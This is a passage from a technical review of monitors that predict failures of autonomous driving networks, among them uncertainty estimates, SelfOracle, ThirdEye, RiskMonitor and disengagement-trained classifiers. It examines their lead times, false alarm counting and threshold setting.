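| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before | 5.3 s |
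| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before | 2.2 s |

The paper concludes that three seconds could be enough time to act, measured from the peak in mutual information to the crash. But a monitor can't detect a peak until the values after it are lower. Waiting for a clear fall would use up some of the remaining time, and the fourth crash came only 1.2 seconds after the peak.

A threshold crossing can trigger an alarm immediately, and 3.5 to 7.5 seconds looks like generous lead time. The trouble is how often crossings happen when nothing is wrong. At both of the thresholds the paper chose for mutual information, 28% of the safe cases were above the line. Suppose that safe driving is above the line 28% of the time and that moments a second apart are independent. The chance of at least one crossing in seven uneventful seconds is then

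$$1 - 0.72^7 \approx 0.90$$

Uncertainty values a second apart are surely correlated, which lowers this figure. If only about three moments in the seven seconds were independent, it would be 63%. Either way, most crashes would have a crossing in the preceding seven seconds even if uncertainty were unrelated to crashing. The time of the first crossing also depends on how far back the search starts. The comparison of 73% with 28% is therefore much better evidence than the crossing times in the table.

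Even that comparison could mislead if the network usually crashed on the same few bends. Mutual information could then separate the two groups just by being higher near those bends, whether or not the car was about to crash. Comparing crashes with safe passes through the same bend would have ruled this out.

### A larger contest at 30 miles per hour

Another group, of software-testing researchers, used the same simulator at twice the speed and built a shared set of recorded failures over three papers. The first, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019), introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that doesn't use the driving network. It uses Pomerleau's idea of reconstructing the camera image, but with a separate network, an autoencoder, that learns to compress and rebuild images from normal driving. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, averaged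 over recent frames, exceeds a threshold fitted to normal driving.

The tests used PilotNet and two other steering networks on three tracks, in sunshine and with night, rain, snow and fog added, for 72 runs of two laps each. An alarm counted only if it fell within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best version of the method predicted 405 of 526 crashes and road departures, or 77%.

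*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, does use the driving network. For each pixel of the camera image, it computes how much a small change would alter the steering angle, and it averages the result over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. The resulting attention map shows which parts of the scene influence the steering. In normal driving the bright areas follow the lane edges, and in an example from shortly before a failure they spread into the background. *ThirdEye* turns these maps into a single score, and one of the best versions measures how much the map changes from frame to frame. That version caught 98% of 349 failures three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44%.

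About two thirds of those failures came from copies of PilotNet that were deliberately made faulty, for example by training them on wrongly labelled data. These copies drove in sunny weather and occasionally left the road.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) added dropout and deep ensembles to this comparison. They used 265 recorded failures from extreme weather and lighting, milder weather, and faulty networks. For each failure, they examined a one-second window of driving that came one, two or three seconds before it, and counted the failure as predicted if the highest uncertainty in that window passed the threshold. They tried dropout rates from 5% to 35% with 2 to 128 passes, and ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. The precision and recall below are averages over all three groups of failures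 and the three lead times.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Computing time per image | Recall in milder weather, 1 s before | The same, 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms | 100% | 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms | 100% | 70% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | under 5 ms | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms | 100% | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms | 98% | 62% |
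| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | about 105 times the ensembles' | 87% | 62% |

Ensembles clearly did best. Dropout caught nearly as many failures but raised far more false alarms. Extra passes didn't help, as 128 passes took 46.9 milliseconds per image and scored slightly worse than 32. This would be expected if the problem comes from masking parts of a single trained network. The computing times are a poor guide to those of current planners, because each of these networks takes up only about 4.7 MB.

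In extreme weather, the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks had a precision of about 42%, and only the ensemble of 50 reached 100%. The abstract's claim that ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks, is therefore stronger than the results support.

The last two columns matter most for a handover. One second before the failure, almost every method caught almost all failures in milder weather. Three seconds before, the methods missed between 21% and 38% of the failures, and the ensemble of 50 networks did no better than the ensemble of 5. With one second left, many of the cars were probably already drifting out of their lane, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres in that time.

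These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Grewal and colleagues picked the best few configurations, and the best threshold for each, using the same failures on which they report the results. The failures also came from existing recordings, while the dropout and ensemble networks were new and had passed a test of driving several laps without leaving the track. The uncertainty scores therefore apparently came from working networks shown images recorded while a different network was steering. For the faulty-network failures in particular, the scores would measure how uncertain working networks were about the view from a car that a faulty network was driving, rather than how uncertain the faulty network was. Such scores could still make a useful alarm, but they are weaker evidence that a faulty policy's own uncertainty reveals its faults.

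### How these studies counted false alarms

Grewal and colleagues describe precision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They take false positives from "nominal simulations" when they define their measures, meaning laps in ordinary sunshine with a fault-free network. But in the results they say that precision comes from "anomalous conditions", and give this as the reason it is lower than the threshold would imply. The earlier ThirdEye paper contains the same two statements, so Grewal and colleagues probably took them from there.

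The choice between them changes what the precision column means. If the false alarms come from sunny laps and the detected failures from fog, precision depends partly on how many runs of each kind are included. Suppose a monitor gives ten false alarms in sunshine and catches ten failures in fog, for a precision of 50%. If the researchers add a second, identical set of foggy runs, it catches twenty failures and its precision rises to 67%, although the monitor is no better. This calculation also leaves out the false alarms that matter most in fog, those that sound when the policy would have coped.

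The definition is the more explicit of the two statements, so this reading is more likely. In that case, the paper has no measurement to support its closing claim of a low or zero false alarm rate in anomalous conditions. If the other reading is correct, every alarm that the ensemble of 50 raised in extreme weather was followed by a failure, which would be a remarkable result.

The original SelfOracle study is clearer because it counts false alarms in normal and altered conditions separately. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the best version flagged 4.6% of the windows in ordinary sunshine and 11.9% of the safe windows in runs with altered weather or lighting. In the altered runs, it gave 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones, a precision of 28%, even though the count leaves out repeated false alarms in a row. A stricter threshold cut the two false alarm rates to 0.2% and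 5.2%, but recall fell from 77% to 56%.

SelfOracle's scores also varied widely between papers. In extreme weather, ThirdEye reports a precision of 23% for SelfOracle, while Grewal and colleagues report 72%. Grewal and colleagues adjusted the time windows to each recording's actual frame rate and used a stricter threshold. These scoring changes tripled the measured precision, a difference as large as most of those between methods in the table above.

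The combined score in these papers needs similar care. Both rank monitors by $F_3$, which weights recall much more heavily than precision:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A monitor that catches every failure but gives three false alarms for each correct one still has an $F_3$ of 77%. Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye improved on SelfOracle's $F_3$ by 142% in extreme weather, from 33% to 80%. But SelfOracle's average precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an $F_3$ of about 68%, which would make the improvement about 18%. Averaging over different kinds of weather could explain part of the discrepancy.

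### Detecting the fog or the failure

An alarm in a foggy run might respond to the coming crash or only to the fog. In a run that is foggy throughout, a monitor that measured only fog density would sound an alarm in the first second and never stop. If the car crashed two minutes later, the alarm would be on three seconds before the crash, and the scoring would count it as a correct prediction with three seconds of lead time, even though the monitor had no information about when the crash was coming.

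The recall of such a monitor does not fall as the time before the crash increases, and several of the strongest results fit this pattern. In extreme weather, the ensembles caught 100% of failures one, two and three seconds ahead. ThirdEye's recall over all its failures was 100% at one second and 98% at three. SelfOracle's performance in the 2019 study hardly dropped even six seconds ahead, which Stocco and Calzana found surprising. They warn that this may be partly because the tracks contained many unusual features throughout.

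ThirdEye's scores for the faulty networks also stayed steady without fog, and Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because those networks are always fairly uncertain. An alarm that detects a badly trained network can help developers fix it before anyone rides in the car, but it gives a driver little indication of when to take over.

Steady recall doesn't prove that a monitor only detects conditions, since a strong warning signal could also stay at its maximum for all three seconds. The tests in milder weather are more informative because recall was lower further ahead of the crash, falling from 100% to between 70% and 79% for the ensembles in the table. These tests used ten intensities each of rain, fog and snow, without the dramatic changes in light. The weather can hardly have changed much in the last two seconds, so something else must have caused the extra alarms. Most likely, the car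 was leaving its lane, and the camera was showing the road from angles that are rare in the training data. Such alarms would give real information about when a crash is coming, but only once the car had started to leave its lane.

One of ThirdEye's examples shows how late such a signal can be. A faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. SelfOracle's reconstruction error passed the threshold only after the car had left the road, when the camera image no longer looked like normal driving. ThirdEye's score had spiked a few seconds earlier.

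The SelfOracle study offers some evidence that the monitor does more than detect fog. It flagged 77% of the windows before failures but only 11.9% of the safe windows in the same altered runs, so it wasn't raising alarms constantly. But the weather in these runs cycled between light and heavy over 60 seconds. If the cars mostly failed when the weather was at its worst, a fog detector would also separate dangerous windows from safe ones. A better test would match each window before a crash with a safe window at the same fog intensity, ideally on the same stretch of road. If uncertainty were no higher before the crash, the monitor would be detecting only the conditions.

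A condition detector can still be useful, because fog usually builds up over minutes, and a car that requests a takeover when the fog begins gives the driver far more time than any crash predictor could. But the driver then has to take over on every foggy trip, including those the policy would have handled safely. Since such an alarm restricts the conditions in which the policy may drive, it should be judged by how many crashes it prevents and how much safe driving it gives up. Neither can be measured from the three seconds before a crash. A monitor that predicts when the policy will fail would let the policy keep driving until it needs help, but the human would then have only seconds to respond.

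Stocco and colleagues base the three-second limit partly on studies of seat belts that tighten automatically before a crash, for which half a second to three seconds is adequate. They also cite earlier work in the Udacity simulator that judged three seconds sufficient to avoid failures at 30 miles per hour. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, also take their three-second horizon from seat-belt research, but they add that it does not guarantee enough time for a safety intervention. Unlike a seat belt, a distracted driver needs time to look back at the road.

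### Newer planners and other simulators

Recent work has moved on from PilotNet and the Udacity tracks, but it mostly tests other kinds of monitor. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing lead time on current planners, in *SRP*. They used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes across several towns and kinds of weather in the open-source simulator CARLA. Three end-to-end planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, controlled the car, and the monitors had to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead.

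None of the monitors in the main comparison uses dropout or an ensemble. The closest is a score called temporal consistency, which measures how much the planned path and the controls have changed over recent moments. As with uncertainty, disagreement is the warning sign, but here it is between successive plans from one network. The results below allow false alarms on at most 5% of safe frames, or up to three seconds per minute of safe driving.

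| Planner | AUROC of temporal consistency | Failures caught | Average lead time, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.72 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 0.75 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 0.81 | 72% | 1.16 s |

It gave an average warning of about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds for the failures it did catch. Two other monitors, which estimate how changes in the surrounding traffic would affect the car's plan, performed close to chance on DriveTransformer and UniAD. Even Liang and colleagues' own monitor, which learns from recorded failures, averaged no more than 1.23 seconds of warning on any planner.

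These lead times are much shorter than the Udacity results would suggest, partly because the two-second window caps them. City driving is also harder to predict than lane keeping on an empty track, because another car can suddenly create danger. The scoring is stricter as well. Liang and colleagues define the task as predicting a failure within a short time, rather than spotting an unusual scene. Their safe frames come from the same benchmark routes as the failures, so a monitor that only detected rain would lose points for every rainy stretch that the planner handled safely.

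*Centaur* (2025) tested uncertainty itself on Hydra-MDP, a modern planner that scores many candidate paths and follows the best one. Its own measure, cluster entropy, identified 62.8% of the frames in which the planner would fail, more than any other uncertainty measure tested. The test classifies individual frames, so it doesn't show how much warning uncertainty would give before a crash. The paper also shows a failure in which the planner's uncertainty was low, and an alarm based on uncertainty would not go off in such a case.

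*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) adapted SelfOracle to camera streams from AlpaSim, the simulator that runs NVIDIA's large Alpamayo model. The adapted version served as a simple baseline for monitors that check whether the model's written reasoning matches its path. The comparison used recorded examples chosen for variety, not to reflect ordinary driving. *Drive the Thoughts* notes that the results do not show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

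*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simple monitors using only the car's visible state and the planner's output outperformed monitors that read the internal activity of VAD. Adding the internal signals to the simple monitors gave no statistically clear improvement. Grewal and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the success of ensembles partly to their access to the network's internals, which SelfOracle lacks. The monitors in the 2026 study don't measure uncertainty the way an ensemble does, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 findings. It does mean that any new uncertainty alarm should have to beat a baseline built from speed, position and planned path.

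The evidence on dropout and ensembles remains weak at higher speeds. Michelmore and colleagues left higher speeds and real driving data to future work, and six years later Grewal and colleagues listed other simulators and physical test vehicles as next steps. In three seconds, a car travels 40 metres at 30 miles per hour and 94 metres at 70. To give the same lead time on a motorway as in the 2024 tests, a network's uncertainty would have to rise when a bend or obstacle is more than twice as far away and takes up far fewer pixels in the camera image.

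## Uncertainty compared with monitors trained to predict failure

Uncertainty is an indirect warning sign, because neither dropout nor an ensemble uses any record of where the policy has failed. An alternative is to train a second model, the monitor, on the policy's past errors so that it recognises the situations that led to them.

One version of this is loss prediction. A loss is the number that training tries to make small, such as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the driver's. Once the policy is finished, engineers run it on recorded drives and compute its loss $L$ at each moment. They then train the monitor $g$ to estimate that loss from the features $h(x)$ that the policy computes for the input $x$:

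$$\hat{L} = g(h(x))$$

On the road, the true loss can't be calculated because there is no human action to compare with the policy's. The monitor estimates the loss instead and triggers the alarm when the estimate is high.

### Errors from recordings the policy has not learned from

A large network can fit its training recordings closely and make few errors on them. A monitor trained on those errors would have few examples of failure and would predict too few failures on new roads. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by dividing about 150,000 short recordings from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the monitor on that network's errors in another, then tested both on the third.

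Splitting the data leaves less of it for the policy to learn from. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, discusses this trade-off for networks that label every pixel of a driving image. If there is too little data to split, Kuhn considers it acceptable to reuse the training images, because a mistake that persists after repeated training on an image will probably recur on similar ones.

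Hecker and colleagues' driving network output a speed and a steering-wheel angle from recent camera frames, speeds and steering angles. They counted a failure when either output differed from the human driver's by more than a set threshold at any point in the next two seconds. The thresholds ranged from 5 degrees and 2 km/h in the strictest definition to 10 degrees and 5 km/h in the loosest.

In the test, the human took over a fixed share of the driving, starting with the scenes that the monitor rated most hazardous. At equal shares of manual driving, the monitor avoided more failures than a trigger based on dropout uncertainty. Hecker and colleagues show that comparison only as curves. The numbers they give are for the gain in safety over handovers at regular intervals:

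| Share of manual driving | 5°, 2 km/h | 7°, 3 km/h | 10°, 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The paper does not define this gain. It can't be the increase in failures avoided, because regular handovers for 40% of the time would avoid about 40% of failures, and 4.5 times that is more than 100%. If the gain compares the remaining failures, then under the loosest definition, 40% manual driving left about 13% of failures with the monitor and 60% with regular handovers. At 10% manual driving, the figures would be 59% and 90%.

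Even on this reading, the result does not show that handovers would make a car safer in practice. The test treats every handover as instant and does not penalize frequent ones, but few people would want an automated car that they had to drive for a quarter of the trip. Many of the failures also happened at intersections, partly because the network had no information about the route. If it went straight on where the human turned right, the test counted a failure, although both choices may have been safe. A trained monitor can learn that intersections produce such disagreements, whereas dropout may miss them because its passes can all predict the average of the two choices.

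### Learning from disengagements

A difference from the human driver is only a rough sign of danger. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) instead used disengagements, the moments when a test car's automated driving ends because the safety driver takes over or the car's own safety system switches it off. They labelled the seconds of sensor data before each disengagement as the run-up to a failure. These labels cost almost nothing extra, since test cars carry safety drivers anyway.

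For the thesis, Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. The data set contained the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uneventful driving. One monitor used the car's speed, steering and acceleration, and another used camera images. A third, described in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used the car's planned paths, with an extra month of recordings.

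Averaging the outputs of all three monitors worked best, classifying 89.1% of moments correctly. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combination caught over 86% of failures with a false positive rate below 15%. These warnings, from real roads, came much earlier than any in the simulator studies.

Successive plans were more informative than a single plan. A classifier given only the curvature and length of one planned path had an AUROC of 0.72. A network reached 0.78 with the same two measurements from three seconds of successive paths, and 0.87 with the full paths. The planned paths became shorter and more sharply curved before disengagements, and in some runs the car repeatedly planned a lane change that it never made.

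Kuhn also compared the trained monitors with an uncertainty measure, the variance in steering angle across an ensemble of five steering networks. This followed Michelmore and colleagues' 2018 approach but used an ensemble instead of dropout. The variance had an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.846 for the monitor that used the car's motion and 0.917 for the best monitor that used images. The ensemble did no better than guessing when predicting failures seven seconds ahead.

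But those five networks had never driven the car. Their variance measured their own uncertainty about steering, and the failures were those of BMW's system, so the comparison shows little about how well BMW's system could have predicted failures from its own uncertainty. A related method by Fridman and colleagues raises an alarm when a separate network's steering differs from the car's. According to Kuhn, it had predicted disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but on the BMW recordings its AUROC was only 0.578.

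The monitors may also be less able to predict failure than their seven-second warnings suggest. Cars drove more slowly throughout the ten seconds before a disengagement than in the uneventful stretches sampled at random from the recordings. A monitor could therefore score well by recognising slow traffic, junctions and construction sites rather than signs that the driving policy was about to fail. The combined monitor's accuracy stayed high over the whole seven seconds, which fits this explanation. Kuhn's analysis of the motion-based monitor's errors also suggests that it had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure.

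Some of the disengagements were automatic, so the car's existing safety checks had already caught the problem. The driver's own interventions matter more, because the car would otherwise have carried on, but Kuhn leaves separating the two to future work. Finally, half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement, far more than in ordinary driving, where a false positive rate of 15% would keep the alarm on for nine minutes of every uneventful hour.

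### A monitor for current planners

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough comparison on recent planners. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, predicts whether the path a planner has just produced will lead to a collision, without changing the planner.

Planners such as UniAD and VAD represent each nearby road user as a list of numbers called a token, and have another token for the car's own plan. They decode these tokens into predicted movements and a planned path. RiskMonitor-T, the basic version of RiskMonitor, uses the tokens directly, weighting each road user's token by its relevance to the plan and turning the result into a score $s$.

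RiskMonitor-G adds geometry. For each road user $a$, it computes how far that road user's predicted position will be from the car's planned position at six moments over the next three seconds. It uses these distances, along with the tokens and the road user's size, class and direction, to compute a separate risk score $r_a$. The final estimate is

$$P(\text{collision}) = \sigma\big(s + \max_a r_a\big)$$

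where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula takes the largest $r_a$ because hitting one road user is enough for a collision.

For training and testing, Xiong and colleagues labelled a plan a collision if following it would have brought the car within one metre of another road user's actual position at any time in the next three seconds. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans met this definition, depending on the planner. Most of these "collisions" are probably near misses, because in VAD's own evaluation only 0.35% of its plans led to an actual overlap at three seconds. For UniAD, the labels apply to the plan before its final collision-avoidance step.

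The tests on recorded drives used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes, and four planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. UniAD was also tested in closed loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images from real scenes and adds a vehicle on a collision course. In the table below, "endpoint spread" is the variance of the sampled plans' endpoints. The "collision rule" is a hand-written check of whether the planned path comes within a metre of where the planner itself predicts other road users will be.

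| Monitor | AUROC, UniAD on recordings | Precision when catching half of collisions, same test | AUROC, VAD on recordings | AUROC, UniAD in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, endpoint spread | 0.640 | 13% | – | 0.504 |
| Ensemble of 5, endpoint spread | 0.599 | – | 0.627 | – |
| Collision rule, one planner | 0.786 | 58% | 0.716 | 0.798 |
| Collision rule, ensemble of 5 | 0.815 | 59% | 0.700 | – |
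| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 | 34% | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 | 63% | 0.907 | 0.872 |

RiskMonitor-G also scored above 0.90 on GenAD and SparseDrive. Dropout was little better than guessing on recorded drives, and it did no better in closed loop. When it caught half of UniAD's collisions, only 13% of its alarms were correct, compared with 8% for random alarms.

The simple collision rule is a stronger competitor. On UniAD, when each method caught half of the collisions, the rule was nearly as precise as RiskMonitor-G and more precise than RiskMonitor-T. But the rule gives a score of zero to every plan with no predicted overlap, so it cannot rank those plans by risk, and they include 39% to 55% of the collisions across the four planners. RiskMonitor-G can rank them. When each method caught 70% of UniAD's collisions, RiskMonitor-G had a precision of 37% and the rule had 19%.

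### Why spread can miss danger

The ensemble results in the table show why uncertainty did badly. Both scores come from the same five networks and the same images, but the AUROC rises from 0.599 to 0.815 when the collision rule replaces the endpoint spread. If $(x_m, y_m)$ is the endpoint of member $m$'s plan, the spread is

$$\mathrm{Var}_m[x_m] + \mathrm{Var}_m[y_m]$$

This formula measures how ambiguous the car's own path is, and an ambiguous path can be safe. It includes no term for other road users.

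Suppose five planners approach an empty junction. Two turn left and three turn right, ending 10 metres to either side of the centre line. The sideways variance is 96 square metres, which is very high, although none of the plans would hit anything. Now suppose all five plan to drive straight into the side of a stopped lorry, on paths within 10 centimetres of each other. The sideways variance is at most 0.01 square metres, too low to trigger the alarm. A collision rule gives the opposite scores, with no plans in conflict at the junction and all five in conflict with the lorry, provided the planners have detected the lorry. Endpoint spread can also be low when the car is creeping past pedestrians, because the planned path is short.

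Most of the improvement seen with the ensemble came from the rule. The rule already had an AUROC of 0.786 with a single UniAD planner, and on VAD the ensemble scored slightly lower than a single planner. Uncertainty about the plan might still help as one input to a risk estimate, but these results give little support for using it alone to trigger the alarm.

However, the test did not use the strongest versions of dropout or ensembles. Xiong and colleagues applied dropout only in a small part of UniAD's planning module and ran four passes, though ten passes raised the AUROC only to 0.667. For the ensembles, they retrained only the later stages, so all five members shared the same perception network. If that network missed a pedestrian, all five members would plan as if the pedestrian were not there. In an ensemble of five complete planners, some could detect the pedestrian while others missed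 it.

### False alarms in continuous driving

Scoring individual frames doesn't show how someone in the car would experience the alarms, because one dangerous situation produces many dangerous frames in a row. Xiong and colleagues therefore grouped consecutive frames into events. They counted an unbroken run of alarms as one false alarm if there was no collision label during the run or in the next three seconds. They counted a collision episode as detected if an alarm came from three seconds before the episode began until it ended.

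| False alarms allowed | Collision episodes detected by RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34% to 54% |
| One every minute | 46% to 69% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71% to 84% |

The ranges cover the four planners. Even the best monitor missed about half of the episodes at a rate of 30 false alarms an hour. A monitor for actual use would need a far lower rate. Xiong and colleagues mention one false alarm an hour, but they could not test that rate because the nuScenes validation drives total only 50 minutes.

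The results also don't show how early the alarms came. An alarm near the end of an episode counts as a detection, so a driver might have had no time to act in some of the detected episodes. The planners entered a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds, which again suggests that the collision label includes many situations a passenger would hardly notice.

### Braking when the alarm sounds

In NeuroNCAP, Xiong and colleagues also made the simulated car brake to a standstill at the first alarm and remain stopped. They ran each of 20 set-ups 50 times, using UniAD with its final collision-avoidance step switched on. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

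| Other vehicle | UniAD alone | With collision rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Coming from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

RiskMonitor-G cut the average collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is much stronger evidence than an AUROC because it shows that many alarms came early enough for an automatic response, although no human driver took part. More than half of the head-on runs still ended in a collision, and a car that stops in its lane may remain in the path of an oncoming vehicle.

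Every run contained a vehicle on a collision course, so needless braking was not penalized. In the validation scenes used to set the thresholds, RiskMonitor-G gave false alarms on 6% to 20% of safe steps. A car that stopped permanently at the first false alarm would make little progress on an ordinary road. The experiment also did not include a car that brakes immediately in every run, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came simply from stopping. The collision rule alone brought the rate down to 33.3%, so the trained monitor accounted for about ten percentage points of the reduction. Xiong and colleagues call the braking a proof of concept and do not claim that it is ready for real roads.

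### Objects the planner never detected

Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions on recorded drives involved an object that the planner did not detect. Human takeover is especially important in these cases, because the planner cannot plan around an object it has not detected, while a human may notice it at a glance.

With thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate, RiskMonitor-G caught 17.5% of UniAD's collisions with undetected objects, compared with 78.8% of those with detected objects. On VAD and SparseDrive, it caught about three quarters of the collisions with undetected objects. UniAD gives the monitor only the road users it is tracking. VAD and SparseDrive give it their 100 most likely candidates, including low-confidence ones, so a weak detection can probably still raise the risk score.

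RiskMonitor also depends on the planner's perception in a more basic way, because it cannot score a UniAD frame in which the planner is tracking no vehicle. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 recorded frames for this reason, and in closed loop a step with no tracked road user could not set off an alarm. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly in front of the car, RiskMonitor-T predicted no crash, and the car crashed a few steps later.

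### The cost of learning from failures

Trained monitors need recorded failures, and collecting enough of them takes a long time. BMW's test fleet took six months of driving to record about 2,500 disengagements, and Kuhn acknowledges that projects with fewer cars would struggle to match this. As the policy improves, failures become rarer, so the data grows more slowly. Each major update can also make older examples less relevant, because the new policy may no longer make the same mistakes.

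A bigger limitation is that the monitor learns from past failures. TUM (2021) explains in a press release about the BMW work that the system can recognise situations at the limits of its abilities only if it has encountered them before. A new kind of obstacle could therefore make the policy fail without the monitor predicting it.

RiskMonitor performed worse on new scenes, even those of a familiar kind. Xiong and colleagues link this to UniAD's planning tokens, which cluster by driving sequence, so tokens from training and test scenes often lie in different clusters. They also retrained the monitors on some simulated scenes and tested them on others, so the results do not show whether a monitor trained on recorded drives would work in the simulator without retraining.

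Part of the problem may be the training data. RiskMonitor learned from the planners' errors on the same 700 nuScenes scenes that the planners were trained on. Hecker and colleagues split their data three ways to avoid this. Training the monitor on errors from scenes the planners had not seen might improve it, but would leave fewer scenes for training the planners.

Uncertainty estimates need no examples of failure, so they could in principle help where trained monitors are weakest. Kuhn found some evidence for this in image-labelling experiments. The trained monitor predicted errors better on average, but dropout and ensembles did better for some rare kinds of object. Combining a trained monitor with uncertainty estimates improved the overall result, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

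### Why ensembles worked on small steering networks

Xiong and colleagues' results seem to contradict the Udacity simulator tests, in which Grewal and colleagues' ensembles caught over 90% of failures, but the two studies measured different things. On an empty track, the car fails by leaving its lane, and the edges of the road are always close. When several steering networks disagree strongly, at least some of their commands would take the car off the road, so disagreement is a fairly good measure of danger. In traffic, the danger depends on where everyone else is going, which the spread of the car's own plans doesn't measure.

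The causes of failure also differed. Many of the Udacity failures happened in fog, rain or darkness that the networks had not been trained on, and epistemic uncertainty is supposed to rise in such conditions. In nuScenes, the training and test scenes come from the same collection, and a plan can pass too close to a parked car even on a familiar street. The safe and dangerous test frames also come from the same drives, so a monitor gains little by recognising bad weather.

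The studies also used different kinds of ensemble. Grewal and colleagues trained complete networks that could differ in every layer, while Xiong and colleagues' planners shared their perception stages. Neither study separates the effect of this difference from the effects of the others. Doing so would require scoring the disagreement of an ensemble of complete modern planners separately for collisions and lane departures, both on familiar roads and in weather missing from the training data.

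## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Someone must choose the threshold at which a monitor's score triggers a request for human takeover. AUROC does not help with this choice because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

### Thresholds from labelled failures

The most direct way to set a threshold is to plot recall against the false positive rate and pick a point on the curve. Michelmore and colleagues did this for mutual information, favouring points with few missed failures because a miss can mean a crash. They chose thresholds of 0.612 for unsafe steering angles in still images and 0.501 for crashes three seconds ahead, so the same measure from one network needed different thresholds for different tasks. The second threshold gave the 73% recall and 28% false positive rate.

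For their braking tests, Xiong and colleagues set the threshold automatically by maximising Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. That may suit a simulator in which about half the samples are dangerous. On an ordinary road there are thousands of safe seconds for every dangerous one, so raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds a great many false alarms.

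The curve used to choose the threshold describes error rates on the sample it was drawn from, which was 200 images in one of Michelmore and colleagues' tests. Similar rates can be expected in later driving only if the conditions and failures are similar, and even then they are not guaranteed.

### Fitting a curve to normal driving

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, who developed SelfOracle, avoid the need for failures by modelling the scores from normal driving. SelfOracle's score is the mean squared difference between the camera image and its reconstruction. If the error at each pixel follows a bell curve, the sum of the squares roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers:

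$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve and $\beta$ its scale. The researchers find the values that make the observed errors most likely, then choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\epsilon$ and set the threshold at

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $x$. In their example, $\alpha$ is 15 and $\beta$ is 392. The average error is then 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.065 for a 1% false alarm rate and 0.076 for 0.1%.

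The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. About 30 independent pixels of equal variance would produce a shape of 15, but a camera image has thousands of pixels. Either the pixel errors largely rise and fall together, or a few pixels dominate. The Gamma curve is useful because it matches the histogram.

The method sets a target rate for false alarms in normal driving but does not limit missed failures. With a 5% target, the versions of SelfOracle had actual false alarm rates between 0% and 5.2% in ordinary sunshine. The version that predicted each image from the preceding ones gave almost no false alarms but caught only 10% of failures.

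The false positive rate also exceeds its target when conditions change. With a 1% target, the best version had a rate of 5.2% in altered weather and lighting. Its windows lasted about three seconds, so that is roughly 62 false alarms an hour instead of 12. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues expected an increase, because the altered tracks look unfamiliar even where the car can handle them.

Grewal and colleagues also fitted a Gamma distribution to dropout and ensemble uncertainty, using the highest score in each one-second window. Here the distribution is just a convenient shape, because the argument about pixels does not apply to these scores. They tried thresholds from 95% to 99.999%, the share of normal windows expected to score below the threshold. Dropout did best at 99% or lower, while the reported ensemble results use 99.9%.

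The strictest threshold allows one false alarm in 100,000 windows. The evaluation set contained 380,717 images, or about ten hours of driving at ten images per second, and most of it was not normal driving. This threshold therefore depends on the fitted curve being right far beyond the observed scores, which the data could not have confirmed.

### False alarms per hour

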